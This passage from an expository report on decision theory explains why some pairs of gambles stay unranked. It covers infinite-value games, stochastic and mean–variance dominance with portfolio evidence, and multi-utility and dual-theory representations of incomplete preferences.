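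Meacham combines his own method with a later proposal of Easwaran's, which cuts off large gains and losses at the same size and lets the cut-off grow. The combined theory also ranks A above the Pasadena game. But Meacham gives an example it cannot handle, which is the symmetric St Petersburg game against nothing.

| Pair | Mean, allowing ±∞ | Expected differences | Weak expectation | Meacham's theory |
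|---|---|---|---|---|
| Petrograd and St Petersburg, same coin | Tie | Petrograd | Unranked | Petrograd |
| Altadena and Pasadena, same coin | Unranked | Altadena | Altadena | Altadena |
| Altadena and Pasadena, separate coins | Unranked | Unranked | Altadena | Altadena |
| A and Pasadena | Unranked | Unranked | A | A |
| Symmetric St Petersburg and 0 for sure | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked | Unranked |

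### Why not call the remaining pairs ties?

An argument by Teddy Seidenfeld, Mark Schervish and Joseph Kadane, which Meacham simplifies, shows the danger of treating every missing preference as a tie. It may seem natural to treat the symmetric game as exactly as good as nothing, since a player is equally likely to win or lose any given amount.

Let S be the St Petersburg game, and suppose one more coin toss follows it. Let X pay double the winnings of S if the extra toss lands heads, and 2 if it lands tails. Let Y do the reverse. S, X and Y each pay 2 with probability one-half, 4 with probability one-quarter, and so on, so an agent who looks only at payoffs and their probabilities must be indifferent among them.

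Suppose that the difference between two equally good gambles is always as good as getting nothing. Then X − S and S − Y are each as good as nothing. If ties are transitive, X − S and S − Y are as good as each other, so the difference between them, X + Y − 2S, is also as good as nothing. This difference equals 2 however the coins land, because one of X and Y pays double S and the other pays 2. The agent would then be indifferent between 2 for sure and nothing.

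Meacham avoids the contradiction by denying that X − S is exactly as good as getting nothing. Neither is better, but adding 1 to one of them would not clearly make it better than the other, so in this report's terms he treats the pair as unranked. Someone who wants complete and transitive preferences has to give up something else. They could reject the principle about differences, or prefer one gamble to another that has the same chances of the same payoffs. In the second case, how good a gamble is would depend on more than its payoffs and their probabilities.

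### Larger number systems

The proof at the start of this section works with any scale whose values are all comparable and whose comparisons are transitive, not just the real numbers. Another approach is therefore to use a scale that includes infinite values. *Surreal Decisions* (2021) uses the surreal numbers, which include many different infinities, for gambles whose prizes are themselves infinitely good or bad.

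Ord uses the hyperreal numbers, which extend the real numbers with infinite and infinitely small ones. Each hyperreal comes from a sequence of real numbers, and an infinite sum corresponds to the sequence of its running totals. The St Petersburg game then has a particular infinite value, and a one-half chance of playing it has half that value.

Sequences that keep overtaking each other are hard to compare. Deciding which is larger requires an "ultrafilter", a rule that determines which sets of positions in the sequence count. The sum 1 − 2 + 3 − 4 + … has running totals of 1, −1, 2, −2 and so on. It is infinite and positive if the odd positions count, and infinite and negative if the even ones do. So a gamble with these probability-weighted payoffs could rank above or below A, depending on the ultrafilter.

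Ord prefers to accept only the comparisons on which all ultrafilters agree, which leaves some pairs unranked. Picking one ultrafilter would make the ranking complete, but the choice would be arbitrary, and nobody can write such an ultrafilter down in full. He describes the same dilemma for endless streams of benefits over time. There, other researchers have proved that any ranking with two modest properties is either incomplete or depends on the axiom of choice, a principle of set theory that lets mathematicians assume certain objects exist without constructing them.

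The standard axioms do not help to choose among completed rankings. *Complex Expectations* (Hájek and Nover, 2008) reports Terrence Fine's result that the axioms are consistent with any finite values for the Pasadena, Altadena and St Petersburg games. An agent could even value Pasadena above Altadena without violating them.

### Bounded utility and restricted domains

Bernoulli's expected utility gives the St Petersburg game a finite value. If the winnings are everything the agent will own, the game is worth 4 with logarithmic utility and about 5.83 with square-root utility. But if the prize for n tosses is raised to 2 to the power 2ⁿ, the expected logarithm is infinite. The economist Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that larger prizes can always make expected utility infinite unless utility has an upper limit.

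If utility is bounded above and below, every gamble has a finite expected utility, so the ranking is complete. But an agent whose utility is bounded and rises with money cannot be averse to every risk. That would require a utility function that is concave everywhere, and such a function falls without limit as losses grow if it rises with money.

Assa and Zimper (2017), in *Preferences over all random variables*, prove that the conflict is not peculiar to expected utility. They consider all gambles whose payoffs depend on a common set of states, and show that complete preferences over them cannot have both of these properties, unless the preferences are trivial:

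- Convexity: if two gambles are at least as good as X, so is any weighted average of their payoffs. An agent who likes to diversify has preferences of this kind.
- Continuity, in a stronger sense than the von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom: if gambles at least as good as X get ever closer to some gamble, that gamble is at least as good as X too, and likewise for gambles at most as good as X. Two gambles are close if their payoffs are very unlikely to differ by much.

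The proof works by averaging gambles. Suppose Y is strictly better than X. Given completeness and continuity, every gamble close enough to Y is also better than X. Take any gamble Z, however bad, and divide the states into n equally likely groups. For each group, form a gamble that pays Y + nZ in that group and Y everywhere else. Each of these gambles differs from Y with a chance of at most 1/n, so if n is large, each is close to Y and therefore better than X. Their average is Y + Z, which by convexity must be at least as good as X. Since Z could be any gamble, so could Y + Z, and no gamble would be worse than X.

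The theorem does not apply to smaller sets of gambles. Assa and Zimper note that on gambles with finite means, ranking by the mean is complete, convex and continuous in a sense suited to that set. A risk-averse agent can also rank all gambles with finite means if their payoffs are never negative, because any increasing concave utility function defined on those payoffs gives a finite expected utility.

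## Why stochastic dominance and mean–variance dominance leave pairs unranked

An increasing concave utility function can rank all four gambles, but someone must first specify the function. Investors often can't, and a fund manager may be choosing for thousands of clients with different attitudes to risk. Dominance relations avoid this problem by ranking one gamble above another only when every agent in a class would agree. They require little information about any particular agent, but they leave a pair unranked whenever two agents in the class disagree.

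*Stochastic Dominance and Expected Utility* (Levy 1992) dates the earliest uses of stochastic dominance to 1932 and its main development to 1969 and 1970. In 1969, Josef Hadar and William Russell, and separately Giora Hanoch and Haim Levy, showed how to compare two gambles for all risk-averse agents at once. In 1970, Michael Rothschild and Joseph Stiglitz explained what makes one gamble riskier than another with the same mean.

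### First-order dominance

Gamble X first-order dominates gamble Y if X gives at least as high a chance of exceeding every payoff level. In terms of the distribution functions, which give the chance of a payoff of x or less,

$$F_X(x) \le F_Y(x) \quad \text{for all } x$$

On a graph, X's curve never rises above Y's. The curves of B and D coincide except between 80 and 100, where D's is at 1 and B's is at one half. So B dominates D, because B is the same gamble with a better prize. First-order dominance ranks only this pair of the six, because the curves cross in each of the other five.

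The relation can also be defined by agreement. X first-order dominates Y exactly when X has at least as high an expected utility for every utility function that never falls as money increases. For smooth functions, integration by parts shows why:

$$E[u(X)] - E[u(Y)] = \int u'(x)\,\big(F_Y(x) - F_X(x)\big)\,dx$$

If X's curve is never above Y's, both factors are at least zero everywhere, so the integral cannot be negative. Conversely, if X's curve is above Y's at some payoff level, a utility function that rises only around that level makes the integral negative.

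A and B illustrate the second half of the argument. Suppose one agent owes 40, another owes 90, and each cares only about paying the debt. A is certain to cover the debt of 40 but cannot cover the debt of 90, while B has a 50 per cent chance of covering either. The first agent therefore prefers A and the second prefers B, although both find more money at least as good as less. They disagree because the curves cross between the two debts.

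### Two payoffs and three

Whether first-order dominance is complete depends on how many payoffs are possible. It is complete when there are only two, as Krishnamurthy (2015) points out in *Structural Results for Partially Observed Markov Decision Processes*. If every gamble pays either 20 or 100, the chance of 100 fully describes the gamble, and the gamble with the higher chance of 100 dominates.

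With three possible payoffs, describing a gamble takes two numbers, such as the chance of getting more than the lowest payoff and the chance of getting the highest. One gamble can be ahead on the first number and behind on the second. For example, if A pays 50 for certain and B pays 20 or 100 with equal probability, A has the higher chance of paying more than 20, but B has the higher chance of paying 100. With any three payoffs, getting the middle one for certain is unranked against a gamble that could pay either of the other two.

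First-order dominance tends to leave more pairs unranked as the number of payoffs grows. Suppose two gambles have the same m possible payoffs, and each gamble's probabilities are random, with every way of dividing up the total equally likely. First-order dominance then ranks the pair with probability 2/m. Choosing probabilities this way is like cutting a stick at m − 1 random points, whose positions are the cumulative probabilities. A gamble dominates if each of its cuts is to the left of the other gamble's corresponding cut. Counting the possible orders of the cuts gives each gamble a 1/m chance of this. So dominance ranks every pair when m is 2, two-thirds of pairs when m is 3, and a fifth when m is 10. Real investments are not random in this way, but the calculation shows how strict it is to require one cumulative probability curve to stay below another throughout.

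### Second-order dominance

Second-order dominance requires agreement among a smaller class of agents, those who want more money and are averse to risk. X second-order dominates Y if X has at least as high an expected utility as Y for every increasing, concave utility function. The torn agent also ranked gambles by agreement, but between only two utility functions.

The definition by distribution functions allows the curves to cross, provided that X is never behind in total area, counting from the left:

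$$\Delta(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} \big(F_Y(x) - F_X(x)\big)\,dx \ \ge\ 0 \quad \text{for all } t$$

The area under a gamble's curve up to a target t is the average amount by which its payoff falls short of t, counting the shortfall as zero when the payoff is above t. For B and a target of 50, this is ½ × 30 = 15. So X dominates Y if X's average shortfall is no larger than Y's for every target.

To see why the two definitions coincide, integrate by parts a second time. If b is at least as large as every payoff,

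$$E[u(X)] - E[u(Y)] = u'(b)\,\Delta(b) + \int_{-\infty}^{b} \big(-u''(x)\big)\,\Delta(x)\,dx$$

An increasing, concave function has u′ ≥ 0 and −u″ ≥ 0, so the result is never negative if Δ is never negative. For the converse, take an agent who wants money up to some target t and has no use for more, so that u(x) is the smaller of x and t. This agent's expected utility is t minus the average deficit. If X has the larger deficit for some target, the agent with that target prefers Y. (The function is flat above t, but a very slight upward slope would make it strictly increasing without changing the verdict.)

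The table gives the areas between the curves for each pair, from left to right.

| Pair | Areas between the curves | First-order dominance | Second-order dominance |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A ahead by 15, then B by 25 | Unranked | Unranked |
| A and C | A ahead by 10, then C by 10 | Unranked | A |
| A and D | A ahead by 15, then D by 15 | Unranked | A |
| B and C | C ahead by 5, then B by 15 | Unranked | Unranked |
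| B and D | B ahead by 10 | B | B |
| C and D | C ahead by 5, then D by 5 | Unranked | C |

Osband and Van Roy (2018) prove in *Gaussian-Dirichlet Posterior Dominance in Sequential Learning* that when the curves cross only once, the gamble whose curve is lower at first dominates if its mean is at least as high. Its lead, which is the running total of the gap between the curves, grows until the crossing and then shrinks, ending at the difference between the means. A's lead over D reaches 15 and then shrinks to 0, so A dominates D. A's lead over B also reaches 15 but ends as a deficit of 10, so neither dominates the other. When the curves cross several times, one has to check the running total at every payoff.

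Rothschild and Stiglitz give a third description, in terms of noise. If two gambles have the same mean, the first dominates the second exactly when the second can be produced by adding noise to the first that averages zero whatever the first pays. Adding or subtracting 20 on a coin toss turns A into C. To turn C into D, a payoff of 30 becomes a five-in-six chance of 20 and a one-in-six chance of 80, which averages 30. A payoff of 70 becomes a one-in-six chance of 20 and a five-in-six chance of 80, which averages 70. The result pays 20 or 80 with equal chance, which is D. Osband and Van Roy's version also covers unequal means, by allowing payoffs to be reduced before the noise is added. Cutting B's top prize from 100 to 80 gives D without any noise.

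### Why B stays unranked against A and C

No combination of cuts and noise can turn A into B, because B has the higher mean. They can't turn B into A either, because they never raise a gamble's worst payoff, and A's worst payoff is 50 while B's is 20.

*Incomplete risk-preference information in portfolio decision analysis* (Liesiö, Kallio and Argyris, 2023) gives a simple test for second-order dominance when all cases are equally likely. X dominates Y exactly when, for every k, the sum of X's k worst payoffs is at least as large as the sum of Y's k worst payoffs. A coin toss has two cases, so only the worse payoff and the total matter. The worse payoff and the total are 50 and 100 for A, 20 and 120 for B, 30 and 100 for C, and 20 and 100 for D. B has the largest total, but A and C both have a better worst case, so the test leaves B unranked against each of them.

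So a pair is unranked whenever one gamble has the higher mean and the other the higher minimum, regardless of the size of the differences. If B's chance of paying 100 is p instead of one half, A dominates when p is at most 37.5 per cent, because B's mean is then no higher than 50. For any larger p short of certainty, the pair is unranked, even if the chance of 100 is 99 per cent. This range corresponds to the possible utilities of 50 in von Neumann and Morgenstern's construction. With the utility of 20 set at 0 and that of 100 at 1, an increasing concave function can give 50 any utility from 0.375 up to, but not including, 1.

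*Meyer Risk Measures* (Laudagé and Liebrich, 2026) retells an example by Moshe Leshno and Haim Levy in which the failure to rank two lotteries looks absurd. One lottery pays 1 dollar for sure, and the other pays 1,000,000 dollars with a 99 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. Second-order dominance does not rank them, because an agent who wants one dollar and has no use for a second has an expected utility of 1 for the first lottery and 0.99 for the other. Hardly anyone has such preferences, but second-order dominance requires unanimity, so this agent's disagreement is enough to leave the pair unranked.

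Agents at the other extreme can also prevent a ranking. In Laudagé and Liebrich's example, the first lottery pays 1,000,000 dollars with a 25 per cent chance and otherwise nothing. The second pays 400,000 dollars with a 75 per cent chance and otherwise loses 100,000. They consider it reasonable to prefer the first, which cannot lose money. But the second has the higher mean, 275,000 dollars against 250,000, so a risk-neutral agent prefers it and the pair is unranked. They therefore leave out agents who are not risk averse enough, and the resulting relation can rank some of these pairs.

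Dominance leaves A and B unranked because the agents with square-root and logarithmic utility have opposite preferences between them. Each agent's preference is clear, so an unranked pair doesn't mean that any individual finds the choice difficult. The rule can fail to rank a pair even when a particular agent's preference is known.

These pairs are not ties either, because raising A's payment from 50 to 51 would break a tie, but it leaves A unranked against B. Under second-order dominance, B is unranked against every sure payment between 20 and 60, and under first-order dominance against every one between 20 and 100. For the agent undecided between the square root and the logarithm, the range was only 44.72 to 52.36.

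### Higher orders of dominance

Third-order dominance, which G. A. Whitmore introduced in 1970, narrows the class of agents again by requiring marginal utility, u′, to be convex, so that it falls more and more slowly as money increases. Among gambles with the same mean and variance, these agents tend to prefer those with a small chance of a large gain to those with a small chance of a large loss.

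Suppose P pays 40 with probability 3/4 and 80 otherwise, while Q pays 60 with probability 3/4 and 20 otherwise. Both have a mean of 50 and a variance of 300. Second-order dominance does not rank them, because P's average shortfall is smaller than Q's for a target of 40 (0 against 5) but larger for a target of 60 (15 against 10). Third-order dominance ranks P higher.

The process can continue for ever. Start with the distribution function and repeatedly take the area under the curve:

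$$F^{(1)}(t) = F(t), \qquad F^{(d)}(t) = \int_{-\infty}^{t} F^{(d-1)}(x)\,dx$$

X dominates Y at order d if its curve F^(d) is never above Y's. Each order ranks every pair that the previous one ranked, and some new ones. A formula that Li, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *Clustering based on Stochastic Dominance*, use for samples of stock returns has this counterpart for gambles, for d of 2 or more:

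$$F^{(d)}(t) = \frac{1}{(d-1)!}\,E\big[\max(t - X,\,0)^{d-1}\big]$$

Higher orders thus raise each deficit to a higher power, which gives large deficits more weight. Yet no higher order places A above B, even though B can fall far short.

B cannot dominate A at any order, because for a target between 20 and 50 B has a positive deficit and A has none. For A to dominate B, its curve would have to be no higher for every t, including very large ones. At the third order, leaving out the common factor of one half, the two curves above 100 are

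$$A:\ (t-50)^2 = t^2 - 100t + 2500$$

$$B:\ \tfrac12 (t-20)^2 + \tfrac12 (t-100)^2 = t^2 - 120t + 5200$$

A's curve is higher once t exceeds 135. At order d, the leading terms cancel in the same way, and the next terms depend only on the means. B has the higher mean, so its curve is lower for large enough t. The same argument applies to B and C, whose third-order curves cross at t = 115.

These crossings lie above 100, the highest payoff in any of the gambles. Li and colleagues' definition compares the curves only within a fixed range of payoffs. If that range is 20 to 100, A's third-order curve is never above B's within it, so the definition would rank A above B even though a risk-neutral agent prefers B. Liesiö and colleagues avoid this mistake by also requiring the dominant gamble's mean to be no lower than the other's.

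Utility functions lead to the same conclusion. Each higher order of stochastic dominance adds a condition on the sign of one more derivative of u. The function u(x) = −e^(−cx), with c above 0, satisfies all of these conditions because its derivatives alternate between positive and negative. Agents with this utility function prefer B if c is below about 0.013 and A if it is above. Both kinds of agent satisfy the conditions at every order, so no order of stochastic dominance ranks A and B.

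### Mean–variance dominance

In 1952 the economist Harry Markowitz published a theory of portfolio choice that uses only each gamble's mean and variance. X mean–variance dominates Y if X's mean is at least as high as Y's and its variance is no higher. A, C and D all have a mean of 50, with variances of 0, 400 and 900, so A dominates C and D, and C dominates D. B has the highest mean and the highest variance, so mean–variance dominance does not rank it against any of the other three.

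Mean–variance dominance does not rank B against A, C or D. Second-order dominance also leaves B unranked against A and C, but it ranks B above D, because B never pays less than D at any position from worst to best. Raising D's higher prize from 80 to 100 gives B. This increases the mean by 10, but it also moves the two payoffs further apart and increases the variance by 700, which mean–variance dominance counts as extra risk.

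The problem is more obvious when we compare B with sure payments. A sure 60 dominates B, but B dominates no sure payment, because a sure payment has no variance. So B is unranked against every sure payment below 60, even a payment of 1, although B always pays at least 20.

According to *An Empirical Comparison of Stochastic Dominance and Mean-Variance Portfolio Choice Criteria* (1973), the mean–variance approach assumes either that investors have concave quadratic utility functions or that they are risk averse and all the gambles belong to a suitable two-parameter family. The normal distributions are such a family. If all payoffs are normally distributed, mean–variance dominance and second-order stochastic dominance agree on every pair.

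If an agent has quadratic utility u(x) = x − kx², with k above 0, expected utility depends only on the mean and variance. The agent prefers D to B when k exceeds 1/180. With such a k, however, utility peaks at a payoff below 90, so the agent would rather have 80 than 100. Anyone who always wants more money prefers B.

Mean–variance dominance also ranks some pairs that second-order dominance leaves unranked. It counts P and Q from the previous subsection as tied, since they have the same mean and variance. If Q pays 1 more in every case, its mean rises to 51 and its variance stays at 300, so it mean–variance dominates P. But an agent with logarithmic utility still prefers P, with a certainty equivalent of 47.57, to the improved Q, with one of 46.73, because Q can still pay as little as 21. A rule that leaves some pairs unranked can therefore still be wrong about the others.

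### Efficient sets

Investors use dominance mainly to discard options. The remaining options, which no other available option strictly dominates, form the efficient set. Sen calls such options maximal. *Spanning Tests for Markowitz Stochastic Dominance* (2018) notes that for every portfolio outside an efficient set, some portfolio in the set is at least as good under the dominance relation.

From the menu of all four gambles, first-order dominance removes only D. Second-order dominance and mean–variance dominance both remove C and D, leaving A and B. Both remove D because A beats it, although only one of them ranks B above D.

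For portfolios of assets, the mean–variance efficient set is a curve called the efficient frontier. It shows the highest mean available for each level of variance, starting from the portfolio with the least variance. Along this curve, a higher mean always comes with a higher variance, so mean–variance dominance cannot rank any two points on it. Choosing among them requires a further criterion, such as a rate at which to trade variance against the mean.

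The second-order efficient set generally differs from the mean–variance efficient set. *Improved Portfolio Choice using Second-order Stochastic Dominance* (2014) reports earlier theoretical findings that the two sets overlap but are not identical. In *Second order of stochastic dominance efficiency vs mean variance efficiency*, Malavasi, Ortobelli Lozza and Trück (2021) found empirically that portfolios on the mean–variance frontier are typically not the best choice for risk-averse investors who always want more money.

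### How many real portfolios remain

Li and colleagues test pairs of stocks for dominance, but their test cannot be used to count the pairs that dominance leaves unranked. They apply it to shares in the American NASDAQ index and the Chinese CSI 100 index, in order to group similar stocks together. For each pair, they take the largest gap between the two stocks' curves, in either direction, and calculate how likely a gap of that size would be if the distributions were identical. They interpret a very low probability as evidence that one stock dominates the other. But the test measures only how different the two stocks are, and curves that cross can also have a large gap between them. With enough data, stocks that paid like A and B would show a highly significant difference even though neither dominates.

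Liesiö and colleagues provide better evidence because they look for the undominated portfolios directly. They quote Levy, who wrote in 1992 that the main drawback of stochastic dominance in finance was the lack of a way to find the efficient set of diversified portfolios. Their method treats each past period as an equally likely case and applies the test based on the k worst payoffs. It searches for portfolios where the sum of the k worst returns cannot rise for one value of k without falling for another.

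They first applied it to ten American industries, using annual returns from 2007 to 2016. Investing entirely in any one of health, high technology or non-durable consumer goods gave an undominated portfolio, so second-order dominance cannot rank these three industries against one another. Three other industries, including manufacturing, appeared in no undominated portfolio.

In these data, a portfolio could be undominated at the third order, and therefore also at the second, without being on the mean–variance frontier. One such portfolio had an expected return of 11 per cent and a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of 17 per cent. Another available portfolio had the same standard deviation and an expected return of 12 per cent. Mean–variance dominance ranks the second portfolio higher, but second-order dominance doesn't, because the first had a higher average return over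 some share of each portfolio's worst years.

In a larger application, Liesiö and colleagues used 204 monthly returns for 49 industries from 2000 to 2016 and generated about 40,000 portfolios that were undominated at the second order. No two of these can be ranked against each other unless their return distributions are identical, which leaves nearly 800 million unranked pairs. The number of portfolios generated depended on how long they ran the search, and the full undominated set contains infinitely many mixtures.

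Yet the relation also excluded more than half of the industries, which appeared in none of the 40,000 portfolios. Five hundred of the portfolios were enough to dominate almost 99.8 per cent of all possible mixtures, by volume. At the third order, four portfolios were enough to dominate more than 99.99 per cent, and about two-thirds of the industries were excluded.

A mixture counts as dominated if any one of the 500 portfolios beats it, even though it may be unranked against most other mixtures, so these percentages are not shares of ranked pairs. The results also treat the historical distribution of returns as the true one. A different 17 years could have produced a different set, and one very bad month can stop a portfolio from dominating another.

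Even so, the pattern matches the four gambles, where dominance rules out C and D but leaves A and B unranked. In the larger application, the undominated portfolios still differed substantially. Among those with the same average return in the worst tenth of months, expected returns ranged from 0.7 to 1.5 per cent a month.

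## Incomplete preferences as sets of utility functions, and what they cost in continuity

Stochastic dominance and the torn agent both rank one gamble at least as high as another exactly when its expected utility is at least as high under every utility function in a set. Any preferences that satisfy the expected-utility axioms other than completeness, with a suitable form of continuity, can be represented this way.

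### The expected multi-utility theorem

Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2001), in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, proved this for payoffs from a compact metric space, such as all amounts from 20 to 100. Their theorem has three conditions:

- The preferences are transitive, and every gamble is at least as good as itself.
- Independence holds: X ≿ Y exactly when αX + (1 − α)Z ≿ αY + (1 − α)Z, for every gamble Z and every α strictly between 0 and 1.
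- The preferences are closed: if Xₙ ≿ Yₙ for every n, and the two sequences of gambles converge to X and Y, then X ≿ Y.

Preferences satisfy all three if and only if there is a set U of continuous utility functions such that

$$X \succsim Y \iff E[u(X)] \ge E[u(Y)] \ \text{ for every } u \in U$$

The agent strictly prefers X to Y if no function in U ranks Y above X and at least one ranks X above Y. X and Y tie if every function ranks them equally, and they are unranked if one function ranks X higher and another ranks Y higher.

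For the torn agent, U contains the square root, which gives the order B, A, C, D, and the logarithm, which gives A, C, B, D. The two orders agree on four of the six pairs, so only A–B and B–C are unranked.

### Why the set exists

The proof turns preferences into geometry. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas (2021), in *Expected utility theory on mixture spaces without the completeness axiom*, set out the method, which they credit to Lloyd Shapley and Manel Baucells. With payoffs of 20, 50 and 100, each gamble is a list of three probabilities. A is (0, 1, 0), B is (½, 0, ½), and the difference A − B is (−½, 1, −½). Independence implies that only the direction of the difference matters. If A is at least as good as B, then X is at least as good as Y whenever X − Y is a positive multiple of A − B. So the agent's preferences are fully described by the set of favourable differences:

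$$K = \{\lambda (X - Y) : \lambda > 0,\ X \succsim Y\}$$

This set is a convex cone, meaning that it contains every positive multiple of its members and the sum of any two of them. Continuity makes it closed, so it includes its boundary. A closed convex cone is the intersection of all the half-spaces that contain it. Each of these half-spaces consists of the differences d for which Σ u(x)d(x) ≥ 0, where the numbers u(x) form a utility function. A difference d is therefore favourable exactly when Σ u(x)d(x) ≥ 0 for all of these utility functions.

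With three payoffs, the cone can be drawn in a plane, because the changes in the chances of 50 and 100 determine the change in the chance of 20. On the earlier scale, with utilities of 0 for 20 and 1 for 100, the square root gives 50 a utility of about 0.47 and the logarithm about 0.57. Under each function, the acceptable changes fill half of the plane, and the torn agent's cone is the wedge where the two halves overlap. Replacing B with A raises the chance of 50 by 1 and lowers the chance of 100 by ½. This changes expected utility by 0.47 − 0.5 = −0.03 under the square root and by 0.57 − 0.5 = 0.07 under the logarithm, so neither this change nor its reverse lies in the wedge.

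Completeness would require that, for every change, the wedge contain either that change or its reverse, or both. Unless the agent is indifferent among all gambles, the wedge is then a half-plane, which a single utility function describes.

How much continuity the proof needs depends on the number of possible payoffs. If there are finitely many, mixture continuity, a condition due to Israel Herstein and John Milnor, is enough. It requires that, for any X, Y and Z, the values of α for which αX + (1 − α)Y ≿ Z form a closed set, and so do those for which Z ≿ αX + (1 − α)Y. McCarthy and colleagues prove that this is also enough for gambles with finitely many payoffs drawn from a countable list, but not from an uncountable one, because in uncountably many dimensions a convex cone can contain the endpoints of all its line segments and still not be closed. Leonetti (2022), in *Expected multi-utility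 representations of preferences over lotteries*, finds the same divide even with a stronger, sequential form of continuity. Amounts of money in whole cents are countable, so the difficulty arises only when payoffs can vary continuously.

### How far the set is unique

Different sets of functions can represent the same preferences. Multiplying a function by a positive number or adding a constant changes nothing, as in ordinary expected utility. Neither does adding a weighted sum of functions already in the set, because if √x and log x both favour X, so does √x + log x. Dubra and colleagues show that this is the only freedom, apart from taking limits. Two sets U and V represent the same preferences exactly when ⟨U⟩ = ⟨V⟩, where

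$$\langle U \rangle = \overline{\mathrm{co}}\,\{\lambda u + \theta : u \in U,\ \lambda > 0,\ \theta \in \mathbb{R}\}$$

and the symbol co with a bar means the smallest closed convex set that contains these functions. So the torn agent's preferences do not reveal whether the agent is undecided between two attitudes to risk or among infinitely many combinations of them.

Adding a utility function whose risk attitude lies between those of the square root and the logarithm can change the preferences the set represents. The fourth root, for example, has a ρ of 0.75, halfway between the square root's 0.5 and the logarithm's 1. Let gamble J pay 4 with probability 5/6 and 64 otherwise, and let K pay 1 with probability 1/3 and 16 otherwise.

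| Utility function | Certainty equivalent of J | Certainty equivalent of K |
|---|---|---|
| Square root | 9 | 9 |
| Fourth root | 7.41 | 7.72 |
| Logarithm | 6.35 | 6.35 |

The torn agent is indifferent between J and K, but an agent whose set also includes the fourth root strictly prefers K. If J paid 0.1 more in every case, the torn agent would prefer J, while the agent with three functions could not rank the two. Being "somewhere between these two levels of risk aversion" is therefore a different preference from being "torn between these two levels", although both give the same results on A, B, C and D.

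### Ranges of certainty equivalents

One could summarise the torn agent by giving each gamble a range of certainty equivalents and ranking X above Y only when X's whole range lies above Y's. Vallentyne and Lauwers compare intervals in a similar way for gambles without a mean.

B's range is 44.72 to 52.36 and D's is 40 to 45. Because the ranges overlap, this rule leaves B and D unranked, even though B has the higher value under both functions. The ranges overlap because B's value under the logarithm (44.72) is lower than D's value under the square root (45), but a person with either attitude to risk would use the same function to value both B and D.

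The rule ranks B above D only if some sure payment is no better than B and no worse than D under both functions. Such a payment would have to be at most 44.72 and at least 45, which is impossible. If one of the two options is a sure payment, the two rules agree.

When both gambles are risky, comparing ranges can fail to rank a gamble below an obviously better one. Adding 1 to both of B's payoffs gives a range of 46.05 to 53.53, which overlaps with B's, so the rule cannot rank the two. The rule also violates independence. It ranks A above C, because A's range is the single point 50 and C's is 45.83 to 47.91. But it cannot rank a 90 per cent chance of B and otherwise A against the same chance of B and otherwise C, because their ranges, 45.22 to 52.12 and 44.83 to 51.91, overlap. Evren (2012), in *Scalarization Methods and Expected Multi-Utility Representations*, points out a similar failure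 of independence in a model by Paola Manzini and Marco Mariotti that is based on utility intervals.

### Aumann's single function

Von Neumann and Morgenstern had already suggested, without working out the details, that incomplete preferences might need a list of utilities instead of one. Aumann, who doubted that rationality requires completeness, gave the first systematic treatment in 1962. His theorem concerns a single function u with two properties:

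$$X \succ Y \Rightarrow E[u(X)] > E[u(Y)], \qquad X \sim Y \Rightarrow E[u(X)] = E[u(Y)]$$

Such a function exists if there are finitely many payoffs and the preferences satisfy transitivity, independence and a weak continuity condition. The condition is that if Y mixed with any amount of X, however small, is strictly better than Z, then Z is not strictly better than Y. Unlike mixture continuity, it allows Y and Z to be unranked.

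If an agent prefers one option to another, Aumann's function gives the preferred option a higher value, but a higher value does not imply a preference. As Evren explains, an agent who maximises the function always chooses an option to which no available alternative is preferred. However, the function ranks every pair, so it cannot show which pairs the agent leaves unranked, whereas Dubra and colleagues' set of utility functions can.

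For the torn agent, √x + log x has both of Aumann's properties, but log x alone does not. The logarithm gives B the same expected utility as a sure payment of √2000 (about 44.72), while the square root ranks B higher. The torn agent therefore strictly prefers B, but someone who maximised only the logarithm might take the payment.

In a correction to the 1962 paper, also titled *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, Aumann (1964) reported that one of the paper's theorems was false as stated. The theorem holds if finitely many linear functions define the preferences, or under a stronger continuity assumption.

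### The dual theory

Utility functions are not the only way to describe aversion to risk. In the dual theory, which the economist Menahem Yaari published in 1987, the agent leaves the payoffs alone and transforms their probabilities. For payoffs that are never negative, the value of a gamble is

$$V_g(X) = \int_0^\infty g\big(P(X > x)\big)\,dx$$

where g rises from 0 to 1. With g(p) = p this is the mean. For a coin toss between a low and a high payoff, it is the low payoff plus g(½) times the difference, so a g(½) below one half makes the agent value the toss at less than its mean. Yaari also replaced independence with a condition about combining payoffs. Instead of mixing the probabilities of two gambles, one averages their payoffs position by position, from worst to best.

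Maccheroni (2004), in *Yaari's Dual Theory without the Completeness Axiom*, extended this theory to incomplete preferences. One gamble is then at least as good as another when every g in a set agrees. Take a set of two functions, one with g(½) = 0.2 and the other with g(½) = 0.4:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| g(½) = 0.2 | 50 | 36 | 38 | 32 |
| g(½) = 0.4 | 50 | 52 | 46 | 44 |

The first function gives the order A, C, B, D and the second gives B, A, C, D, so this agent leaves the same pairs unranked as the torn agent. Existing wealth adds a fixed amount to every payoff and the same amount to V_g, so the dual agent leaves these pairs unranked however rich it is. But the torn agent ranks them once its existing wealth exceeds 25, because the logarithm then also ranks B above A and C.

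Second-order dominance belongs to both theories because it is also the ranking on which all risk-averse dual agents agree, whatever their function g. The test that compares the sums of the k worst payoffs takes the dual approach because it weights payoffs by their rank.

### When continuity forces completeness

The theorem of Dubra and colleagues assumes that weak preference is preserved in the limit when gambles converge. It does not assume that strict preference is preserved under small changes to the gambles. Together, the two assumptions would rule out unranked pairs.

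Schmeidler (1971), in *A Condition for the Completeness of Partial Preference Relations*, proved the general result in a two-page note. Suppose that a reflexive and transitive relation ≿ on a connected topological space has at least one strict preference, and that for every X:

- the sets {Y : Y ≿ X} and {Y : X ≿ Y} are closed;
- the sets {Y : Y ≻ X} and {Y : X ≻ Y} are open.

Then ≿ is complete. A space is connected if it cannot be split into two disjoint, non-empty open sets. The set of all gambles over some fixed payoffs is connected, because one can move gradually from any gamble to any other by mixing them. The four gambles on their own are four separate points, so the theorem does not apply to them.

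The proof uses connectedness twice. First, suppose X ≻ Y. The gambles that are strictly better than Y or strictly worse than X form an open set. Replacing "strictly" with "weakly" adds no gambles, because any gamble that ties with Y is strictly worse than X, and any gamble that ties with X is strictly better than Y. So the set is also closed. In a connected space, a non-empty set that is both open and closed is the whole space, so every gamble is strictly better than Y or strictly worse than X.

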